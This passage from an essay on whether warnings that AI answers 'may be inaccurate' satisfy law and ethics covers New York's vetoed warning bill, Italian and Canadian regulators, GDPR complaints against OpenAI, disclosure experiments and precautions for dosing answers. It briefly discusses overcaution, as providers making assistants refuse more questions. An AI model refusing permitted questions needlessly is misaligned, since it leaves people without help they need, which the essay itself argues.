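| Italian Consumer Code | Bans misleading omissions, which may include a missing warning of error | In force; authority closed three AI cases without finding an infringement |
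| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Counts it as part of the overall impression | In force |
| Canadian privacy laws | Count it among the steps towards accuracy | In force; findings against OpenAI in May 2026 |
| EU GDPR, accuracy principle | Probably doesn't accept it in place of accuracy | In force; complaint against OpenAI pending |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Doesn't let a warning alone, or a contract, remove liability | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
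| New York professional-advice bill (S7263) | Would stop operators from escaping liability merely by telling users they are talking to a chatbot | Introduced in 2025 |

### Laws that require a notice

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and reach users no later than their first interaction. Blanchard and colleagues see this as partly the same approach as a disclaimer, but the content is different. The man with the four tablets knew he was talking to a machine. A provider that tells users only that they are dealing with an AI system has complied with the rule, however often the assistant's answers are wrong.

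Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to state their level of accuracy in the instructions for use. That comes close to the error rate missing from standing notices. But the instructions go to deployers, and a general assistant that answers a question about a painkiller probably isn't a high-risk system.

New York nearly made AI disclaimers compulsory. Its legislature passed a bill on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), that would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice that its output may be inaccurate. The maximum penalty would have been $1,000 per violation, and each time a user didn't get the notice would have been a separate violation, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills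 Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). A fault that hid the notice from 10,000 people on one visit each could therefore have cost a provider up to $10 million.

An earlier version, summarised by the New York State Senate (2025), called for a notice "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" of possible errors. That is stricter than requiring a conspicuous notice, because people can see the same notice repeatedly without thinking about it.

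Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she objected to one inflexible rule for every generative system. The rule would have covered artistic work that nobody is meant to take as fact, and might have violated free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied Hochul about it.

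The point about art is fair. A warning that a poem may be inaccurate is silly, and a narrower bill could have exempted poems. The constitutional point is weaker for assistants that answer factual questions, because American courts often let governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, and few people dispute that chatbots can be inaccurate. OpenAI already displays such a notice, so the wording is unlikely to have been its main objection to the bill, and the penalties may have mattered more.

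Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. A notice is an odd remedy for false allegations, since it helps the person accused only if readers heed it. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with the governor's office next year.

Compulsory warnings can also protect the companies that print them. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings barred state-law claims that later advertisements should have warned smokers more clearly. A New York statute wouldn't automatically have barred similar claims under New York law, but a provider would surely have told juries that it had displayed exactly the warning the state required.

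Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, obtained warnings under existing law. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, the authority suspected that DeepSeek had not clearly told users that it might invent answers, which could be an unfair commercial practice under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Consumer Code. Those articles cover misleading omissions as well as false statements, so a company can break them even if everything on its website is true.

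Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reported in January that Italy's competition authority had accepted DeepSeek's commitments and closed its case. In April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had also closed cases against Mistral, a French company, and NOVA AI, a Turkish service that gives access to several chatbots. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, with links to more information, and made it clearer before people register or pay that answers may be unreliable and need checking. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use, which were available only in English, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. It agreed to invest in technology that reduces false answers, but acknowledged that no current technology can prevent them entirely.

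The commitments that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI made to Italy's antitrust authority are binding, but the authority found no infringement and, as PPC Land (2026) reports, fined nobody. It therefore didn't establish that Italian law requires such a warning, or that a warning is enough to comply. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, which mentions a 120-day period to comply before fines become possible, goes too far in calling the result a concrete benchmark for adequate disclosure. GALA thinks the authority particularly welcomed DeepSeek's technical commitment because it addressed the cause of the problem. If so, the authority wanted more than warnings, even though it had set out to get better ones.

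### Laws that count a notice as one factor

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The FTC judges a message by its "net impression", which is what a reasonable consumer would take from the whole message. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone, but the misleading point must be likely to affect what consumers do.

A federal appeals court applied the test in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* in 2006. The defendants had mailed cheques for $3.50 to individuals and small businesses. Small print on the back disclosed that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The court held that a mailing can deceive through its net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures.

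A notice can still help a company under this test if people see it and it changes what they understand. Under the FTC's guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't make up for a false one by contradicting it.

The test is easiest to apply to the companies' marketing. If a company promotes its assistant as reliable and warns of mistakes in small type, the FTC can ask which message customers took away. A single answer is harder, because the approval of 2,000 mg wasn't an advertisement. The FTC would probably have to show that the product as a whole gave people a false idea of how reliable it was on such questions. The provider could cite the survey by Kelley and colleagues, in which only about 2% of people thought AI never makes mistakes. That reply is weaker for medicines, because people can know that an assistant sometimes errs and still badly overestimate its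 reliability on doses.

The law also gives providers a reason to keep their notices vague. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. A provider that publishes an error rate could face a similar complaint if the figure is wrong, a risk it avoids by saying only that its assistant "can make mistakes", which will never be false.

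States enforce their own consumer laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

The most detailed official assessment of ChatGPT's notice is in a privacy investigation, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published in May 2026. The regulators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and did their own testing between November 2023 and May 2024.

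Canada's federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as its purposes need, so the regulators didn't expect perfection. They judged accuracy by what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT, rather than by OpenAI's description of its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting likely words. Under that description, almost any fluent sentence about a person would be accurate enough. An error in a wedding speech matters much less than one in assessing a housing application, and the regulators reasoned that users need to know how accurate the answers are to decide whether they are good enough for the task.

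The notice didn't give users that knowledge. It was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, not beside the answer. Caveats within answers appeared inconsistently, sometimes only in the first reply of a conversation. GPT-3.5 showed no sources, so users had no practical way to check its answers about people. When the investigators asked ChatGPT to confirm its false claim that an academic had worked on a particular project, it confidently did so.

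OpenAI couldn't have given users a useful accuracy figure anyway, because it had never measured how accurate these models were about individuals. It cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate for ChatGPT, but that study tested summaries of documents supplied to the model. The regulators faulted OpenAI for both the missing measurement and the inadequate notice. Their position is close to the moral requirement that a warning should give people a fair chance to understand the particular risk.

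The Canadian regulators found it inadequate to place a notice below the chat, but the Italian authority accepted permanent warnings there. The two were applying different laws, and a notice's size and wording matter as well as its position. Still, a provider can't assume that a notice that satisfies one regulator will satisfy another.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada now considers the complaint conditionally resolved. Its *Backgrounder* lists among the improvements a web search feature that cites sources so users can verify information themselves. That assessment is rather generous, because cited pages often fail to support an answer and few people open them. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because its law defines the duty more narrowly.

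These privacy laws protect only information about identifiable people, so no privacy regulator could have acted on the paracetamol answer.

### Laws that don't accept a notice as a defence

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has twice complained that ChatGPT breaks this rule. The first complaint, described in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI answered that it couldn't correct the date. It could block information in response to certain prompts, but only by blocking everything about him.

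In the second, far worse case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. It got his home town and number of sons right. A noyb lawyer argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that adding a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". The complaint, noyb (2025), goes further and treats OpenAI's warning that output may be inaccurate as an admission that the company can't comply. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine.

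Like Walters's similar argument about negligence, this argument isn't enough on its own, because the GDPR requires only reasonable steps. But noyb is right that a warning to readers isn't a step towards erasing or correcting the story, which Holmen worried someone might read and believe.

In a statement relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it was still researching ways to reduce such errors and that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. noyb accepts that ChatGPT now searches the web for information about people and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but suspects the false data may remain in the system.

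No regulator has decided the Norwegian complaint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been the lead authority since June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it. A task force of the EU's data protection authorities came closest to an official answer in a preliminary, non-binding report in May 2024. It concluded that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability helps prevent misunderstandings but isn't enough to comply with the accuracy principle, which supports noyb's position. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, PPC Land reports, so that case doesn't settle the question either.

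OpenAI could also dispute whether the accuracy principle applies. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A provider might argue that its notice makes every answer look less like fact, but that argument would be hard to make about a story that included Holmen's actual town and number of children.

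The new Product Liability Directive is the strictest of these laws about warnings, but it covers fewer harms. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. It could therefore cover the harm to the man's liver, but not Moffatt's air fare or the falsehoods about Walters.

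Companies can't limit or exclude this liability by contract, so a term that makes users "solely responsible" wouldn't block such a claim. Warnings count when a court assesses whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A standing notice is even broader than such a list, since it covers every error without naming any. The notice might still reduce what the company pays, because a court can lower the damages if the injured person was also at fault. A specific caveat that the person ignored would be much better evidence of fault than the standing notice.

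Whether a false answer can be a defect at all is less clear. The preamble excludes information as such, including the content of e-books and media files. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

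A provider will argue that its assistant's answer is like the column. The best reply is that the newspaper only carried advice a person had written, whereas the assistant generated its advice with software. A program that checks a dose against the wrong limit seems defective in much the same way as a thermometer that reads two degrees low. The reply is less persuasive when an assistant accurately repeats a mistake from a web page. No court has yet decided this point under the new directive, and a ruling will determine whether the directive matters much to people who act on wrong answers.

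New York's bill on professional advice, S7263, would deal with false answers more directly. As introduced, it would make a chatbot's operator liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields such as medicine and law. An operator couldn't disclaim this liability merely by telling people that they are dealing with a non-human system. That clause concerns the kind of notice that Article 50 requires, not a warning that answers may be wrong. The bill doesn't seem to have become law. If it did, many operators would probably stop their assistants from answering medical questions, including those the assistants answer correctly.

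### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a broader rule in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned with "careless speech", their term for answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or bias. Each error may be small, but they fear that together the errors will gradually degrade what a society knows. Product liability law hardly covers this harm because it requires an injured person who can trace the injury to a defect.

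"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, which apply to particular sectors. Scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians have such duties, and a German court has held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The paper builds on these precedents to propose that providers have a duty to reduce careless speech and to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. Since this duty concerns how a provider builds its model, a notice couldn't fulfil it.

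One objection to a legal duty that governs the answers themselves is that somebody has to decide what is true, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. American law is especially wary of this. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, refusing to treat false statements as generally unprotected speech. Even a one-line warning raised constitutional doubts for Hochul, and a duty covering the answers would raise many more. In Canada, OpenAI asked the regulators to take freedom of expression into account. They accepted that ChatGPT's answers may be a form of expression but still found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules.

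The objection is strongest for history, politics and religion, where a model could comply only by taking a side or refusing to answer. It is much weaker for facts such as the dose printed on a medicine packet. Democratic processes may be a good way to decide how a model should treat disputed subjects, but they should not determine how much paracetamol is safe. A duty to take reasonable care over facts that a provider can readily check would avoid much of the difficulty, though it would also leave out many of the subtle errors that worry Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

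One objection is that such a duty would slow down useful products and favour large companies, which can afford the testing and the lawyers. Providers might also protect themselves by making their assistants refuse more questions, and refusals also harm people, such as a parent who can't reach a pharmacist at night. These are good arguments against requiring every answer to be true, which no provider could achieve. They are less convincing against a duty of reasonable care, because a small company that can't afford to test its assistant on medicines can still offer it for other subjects.

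## What must an assistant and its provider do besides warn?

A warning could do harm if the people who issue it then become less careful about what they say. Psychologists have found something like this in human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest.

### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether advisers give worse advice after admitting that they have a reason to be biased. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 student participants were either advisers or estimators. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one group,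 estimators could read in bold type under the advice that the adviser gained from high guesses.

| What the adviser gained from | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average guess | Average error of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when the estimator didn't know how they were paid, and $7.10 above when the estimator did. Estimators seemed to discount advice more when they knew how the adviser was paid, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

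Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why a warning may lead an adviser to exaggerate. He may feel freer to exaggerate because the other person has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Or he may exaggerate to make up for how much he expects the other person to discount his advice.

The jars held $18.16 on average and most people underestimated the amount, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average, largely avoided this problem. Disclosure raised the biased advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000 and cut the estimators' earnings per house from $1.37 to $0.87. The effect on advisers reappeared in a later replication.

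Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own finding, but the point is reasonable, since biased advice in real life is usually hard to tell from an honest mistake. Professional advisers may also behave better than students because they are trained to put clients first.

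Concern for reputation may not keep advisers honest once their conflict of interest is disclosed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let clients rate their advisers from one to five stars and choose whom to consult. The 36 advisers showed no systematic bias when their conflict was secret, but they did when clients knew about it.

### Does this happen to AI companies?

These advisers all stood to gain from a particular wrong answer. A chatbot's notice warns only that the system makes mistakes, and the model that writes the answer presumably feels no relief at having warned anyone. But the people who decide how much testing to pay for might relax. No published experiment seems to have tested for this effect in AI companies.

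A notice probably doesn't stop a provider from improving its models. ChatGPT already carried one when OpenAI made gpt-5-thinking much more accurate than GPT-4o, though the notice might still have slowed the work. Cain and Banker mention a simpler danger that doesn't depend on a psychological effect, which is that organisations may rely on disclosure instead of removing the problem.

Disclosure doesn't always weaken the incentive to do better. *Nothing to Declare* concludes from three experiments that disclosure can help when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest, presumably because they would then have nothing to admit. The disclaimer "can make mistakes" gives a provider no such incentive, since no provider will ever be able to remove it. A notice that "this assistant often misses single-dose limits" would embarrass the provider, which could remove it by fixing the fault.

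### Before the user sees an answer

The earliest precaution is to decline to answer, or to ask a question, when the assistant lacks grounds for an answer. The assistant therefore needs a way to tell when it lacks them. Blanchard and colleagues cite semantic entropy, a method in which a system answers the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Answers that differ widely suggest that the model is guessing. The method would probably have missed the 2,000 mg error, because GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers nearly always agreed.

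Missing facts about the user are easier to detect. A provider can list what any dosing answer depends on, such as age, liver disease and other medicines, and have the assistant ask for whatever the user hasn't mentioned. This would help because, as Bean and colleagues found, people don't know what to tell a model.

An unpublished experiment in Cain's dissertation suggests why withholding a doubtful figure can be better than giving it with a warning. The researchers gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them questions such as the population of the United States. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. People may find it hard to disregard "2,000 mg" once they have read it.

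Saying plainly that no data exist can also work. Blanchard and colleagues list such statements among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, though they doubt that an organisation's assistant would volunteer them.

If the assistant answers, it can state only what a source supports. Giving the model the source isn't enough. Kousar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini approved many prohibited doses even when it had a sheet of dosing facts. The provider has to restrict the model's output as well as its input, for example by having the assistant answer questions about doses with the label's own instructions. Copying suits questions whose answers are printed on a packet, though it made Bing Chat's answers to broad questions about society less helpful.

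The system can then test each citation before anyone sees it:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims and pairs each with the page cited for it.
2. A second model judges whether the page supports the claim.
3. If it doesn't, the system looks for a better source, rewrites the claim to match the page, or removes the claim.

Removing only the link would be a mistake, because the failed test is also a reason to doubt the claim.

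Suppose that 250 of an assistant's 1,000 citations don't support their claims. If the test catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, it rejects 200 bad citations and 75 good ones. Users then see 725 citations, of which 50 are bad, so the share of bad citations falls from 25% to about 7%. The example is invented, but it shows that even a mediocre test can be useful.

Researchers built SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE to audit finished answers, so their results don't show how well such a test would work in a live product. The test could also make the same mistake as the assistant and accept the label's daily limit as support for a single dose.

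### While the user reads it

Blanchard and colleagues find more reliable effects from features that make checking easier, and a quoted passage beside the claim does this. The choice of passage matters, since a system that looks for a line agreeing with its answer will tend to find one. For a medicine, quoting the whole dosing instruction would be safer because it gives both limits.

A provider can also tell users where its system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They asked 225 people to identify fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. Some worked alone, and others had suggestions from a simulated AI that was supposedly 90% accurate. But ten of the 30 items came from particular categories, such as similar-looking woodpeckers, on which the AI was right only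 20% or 40% of the time. One group saw the AI's accuracy for the category beside each of these ten items.

Adding the descriptions to the AI didn't significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, so Blanchard and colleagues are too generous in summarising the results as an improvement in all three. Still, on the reviews and the birds, people with both the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, while people with only the AI did not. The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's suggestions accepted errors that the others avoided.

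The descriptions didn't help people judge reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was right about only 20% of these reviews. Since every review is either fake or genuine, people could have been right 80% of the time by always reversing its verdict, yet those who saw the figure did no better. Cabrera and colleagues think these people didn't know whether to override the AI even when it was probably wrong. A description for the man with the four tablets should therefore also tell him what to do: "This assistant often misses single-dose limits. Look for the words 'at one time' on the packet."

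A provider that knows about a fault should usually fix it, but Cabrera and colleagues point out that retraining a model to remove one fault can cause others and may require data that is hard to get. These difficulties are a good reason to describe the fault to users in the meantime. They are a weaker excuse for leaving dosing errors unfixed, because a separate program could compare the dose with the label without changing the model.

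A provider that admits specific weaknesses may lose some users. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, banners warning that the chatbot might flatter people made participants slightly less likely to use it again. The descriptions of the simulated AI did not significantly affect people's trust in it or how likely they were to use it again.

### Making people stop and think

Some designs make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing functions" on decisions about nutrition. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explaining the suggestions did.

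People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so a provider that relied on such designs would give the least help to the users least inclined to question an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance and reduce trust.

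Deciding first would hardly have helped the man with the tablets. He had never heard of a single-dose limit, so he would probably have decided that four tablets were fine, and the assistant would then have agreed with him.

MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried a gentler approach with 140 of Accenture's research staff, who used ChatGPT's output to write two summaries of company profiles. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, orange marked statements that might be false, blue marked information from the prompt that the output had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources. One group saw all three colours, another saw two and a third saw none.

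People who saw all three colours found more errors and omissions but took longer. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that two colours, for errors and omissions, gave the best balance. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the experimenters' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, says accuracy can improve without a significant increase in time. None of these accounts gives the size of the improvement. Accenture, where Chakraborty is an executive, developed the tool. He calls it "hypothetical", which may mean the researchers prepared the highlights in advance. If so, the experiment tested whether people use good highlights, but not whether software can produce them.

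The answer about paracetamol went wrong by leaving out the single-dose limit, which makes the blue text the most interesting part of this tool. But the tool marked an omission only if the missing information was in the user's prompt, and the man hadn't mentioned the limit. To mark it as missing, a system would have to compare the answer with the label.

### After the error comes to light

When a provider discovers that its assistant has been approving double doses, it can correct the next version. It can also search past conversations for the same error and tell the people who received it, most of whom won't otherwise find out. Carmakers do something similar when they write to the owners of cars with faulty brakes.

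The evidence that corrections work is indirect. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a short correction reduced the influence of a misleading article, but people read it soon after the article, and it identified the problem. A correction sent weeks later might do less, and Cain cites research in which people kept their beliefs after the evidence for them was discredited. A correction also couldn't undo any harm from the tablets the man had already taken, though it could stop him from taking four more next month.

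Searching conversations about health intrudes on users' privacy. A provider could reduce the intrusion by having software look for the particular error and show the correction in the app, without any employee reading the conversation. It should also send corrections only for errors that matter, since people who receive one every week will stop reading them.

### A snake plant and a painkiller

Requiring all of this for every answer would be unreasonable. Stackpole reports similar advice from the Accenture and MIT team, who recommend fitting the "speed bumps" to the risk. The question about 2,000 mg of paracetamol warrants more of these measures than one about how often to water a snake plant.

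| Precaution | Snake plant | Paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| Ask or decline | Seldom necessary | Ask about age, illness and other medicines, and decline if no reliable source confirms the dose |
| Keep to the source | Ordinary care in summarising | Give the label's dosing instructions |
| Test citations | Check a sample of answers | Check every answer |
| Describe known weaknesses | On a help page | Beside the answer, with what to look up |
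| Correct past errors | In the next version | Tell the users who received them |

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. If the user will act on the answer without checking it, giving it does more good than harm on average only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is equivalent to *p* > *L*/(*L* + *b*).

Suppose a right answer to either question saves the user five minutes. If a wrong answer about the plant wastes 15 minutes of his time, the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong dose makes him ill for two weeks, or about 20,000 minutes, it should answer only when it is more than 99.97% likely to be right, which allows about one error in 4,000. No confidence rating described so far comes close to supporting a claim of such accuracy, but a comparison with the label might.

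The provider's knowledge matters as well as the stakes. If it has tested its assistant carefully on medicines and found no weakness with single doses, and the assistant then gets one wrong, the provider may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask. But once its own tests, a user's complaint or a published study has revealed the weakness, it can't let the assistant keep answering in the same way. For the plant, it could reasonably leave even a known weakness until the next version.

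A provider can't reduce its duty to users by avoiding tests of its assistant. High stakes are themselves a reason to find out how often the assistant fails, and the Canadian privacy regulators faulted OpenAI for not having done so. A low-stakes topic, such as snake plants, doesn't need a special study.

### People with no better source

Providers can reply that such demands would make assistants slower, vaguer or unavailable, and that this would most hurt people with nobody else to ask. Someone who can't afford a doctor may prefer an answer that is right 95% of the time to no answer. Overcaution is a real danger, as the reminder given to GPT-5.4-mini showed.

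The calculation supports this reply to some extent. A right answer was worth only five minutes to the man because he could have read the packet. For someone in pain with no packet and nobody to ask, it might be worth ten hours of relief, or 600 minutes. In that case, the assistant should answer if it is more than about 97% likely to be right. So a provider that set one very strict standard for everyone would harm some of the people it meant to protect.

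But people without a better source are also the least able to catch an error, and they need the right dose as much as anyone. Precautions that improve the answer help them more than precautions that ask them to do something. The assistant can compare a dose with the label without any effort from the user, and a short delay to test a citation matters little to someone who would otherwise wait until morning. Making people decide first is much harder to justify when they asked because they didn't know.

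An assistant that can't vouch for a dose can still quote the label for that exact product, explain what it doesn't know, or give the number of a poisons helpline. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people lose much when an assistant declines, since participants without a model chose what to do about as well as those with one. But the participants without a model had the internet and the National Health Service's website, so the result offers little reassurance about people who have neither.

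The reply is most convincing for questions that no label settles, such as whether a rash can wait until Monday. The assistant can't look up the answer to these, and a refusal may leave a sick person to guess. The provider can still have it ask about the symptoms that would make waiting dangerous, then give a cautious answer that includes what should change the user's mind. That takes longer than a confident "yes", and some users will find the questions annoying.
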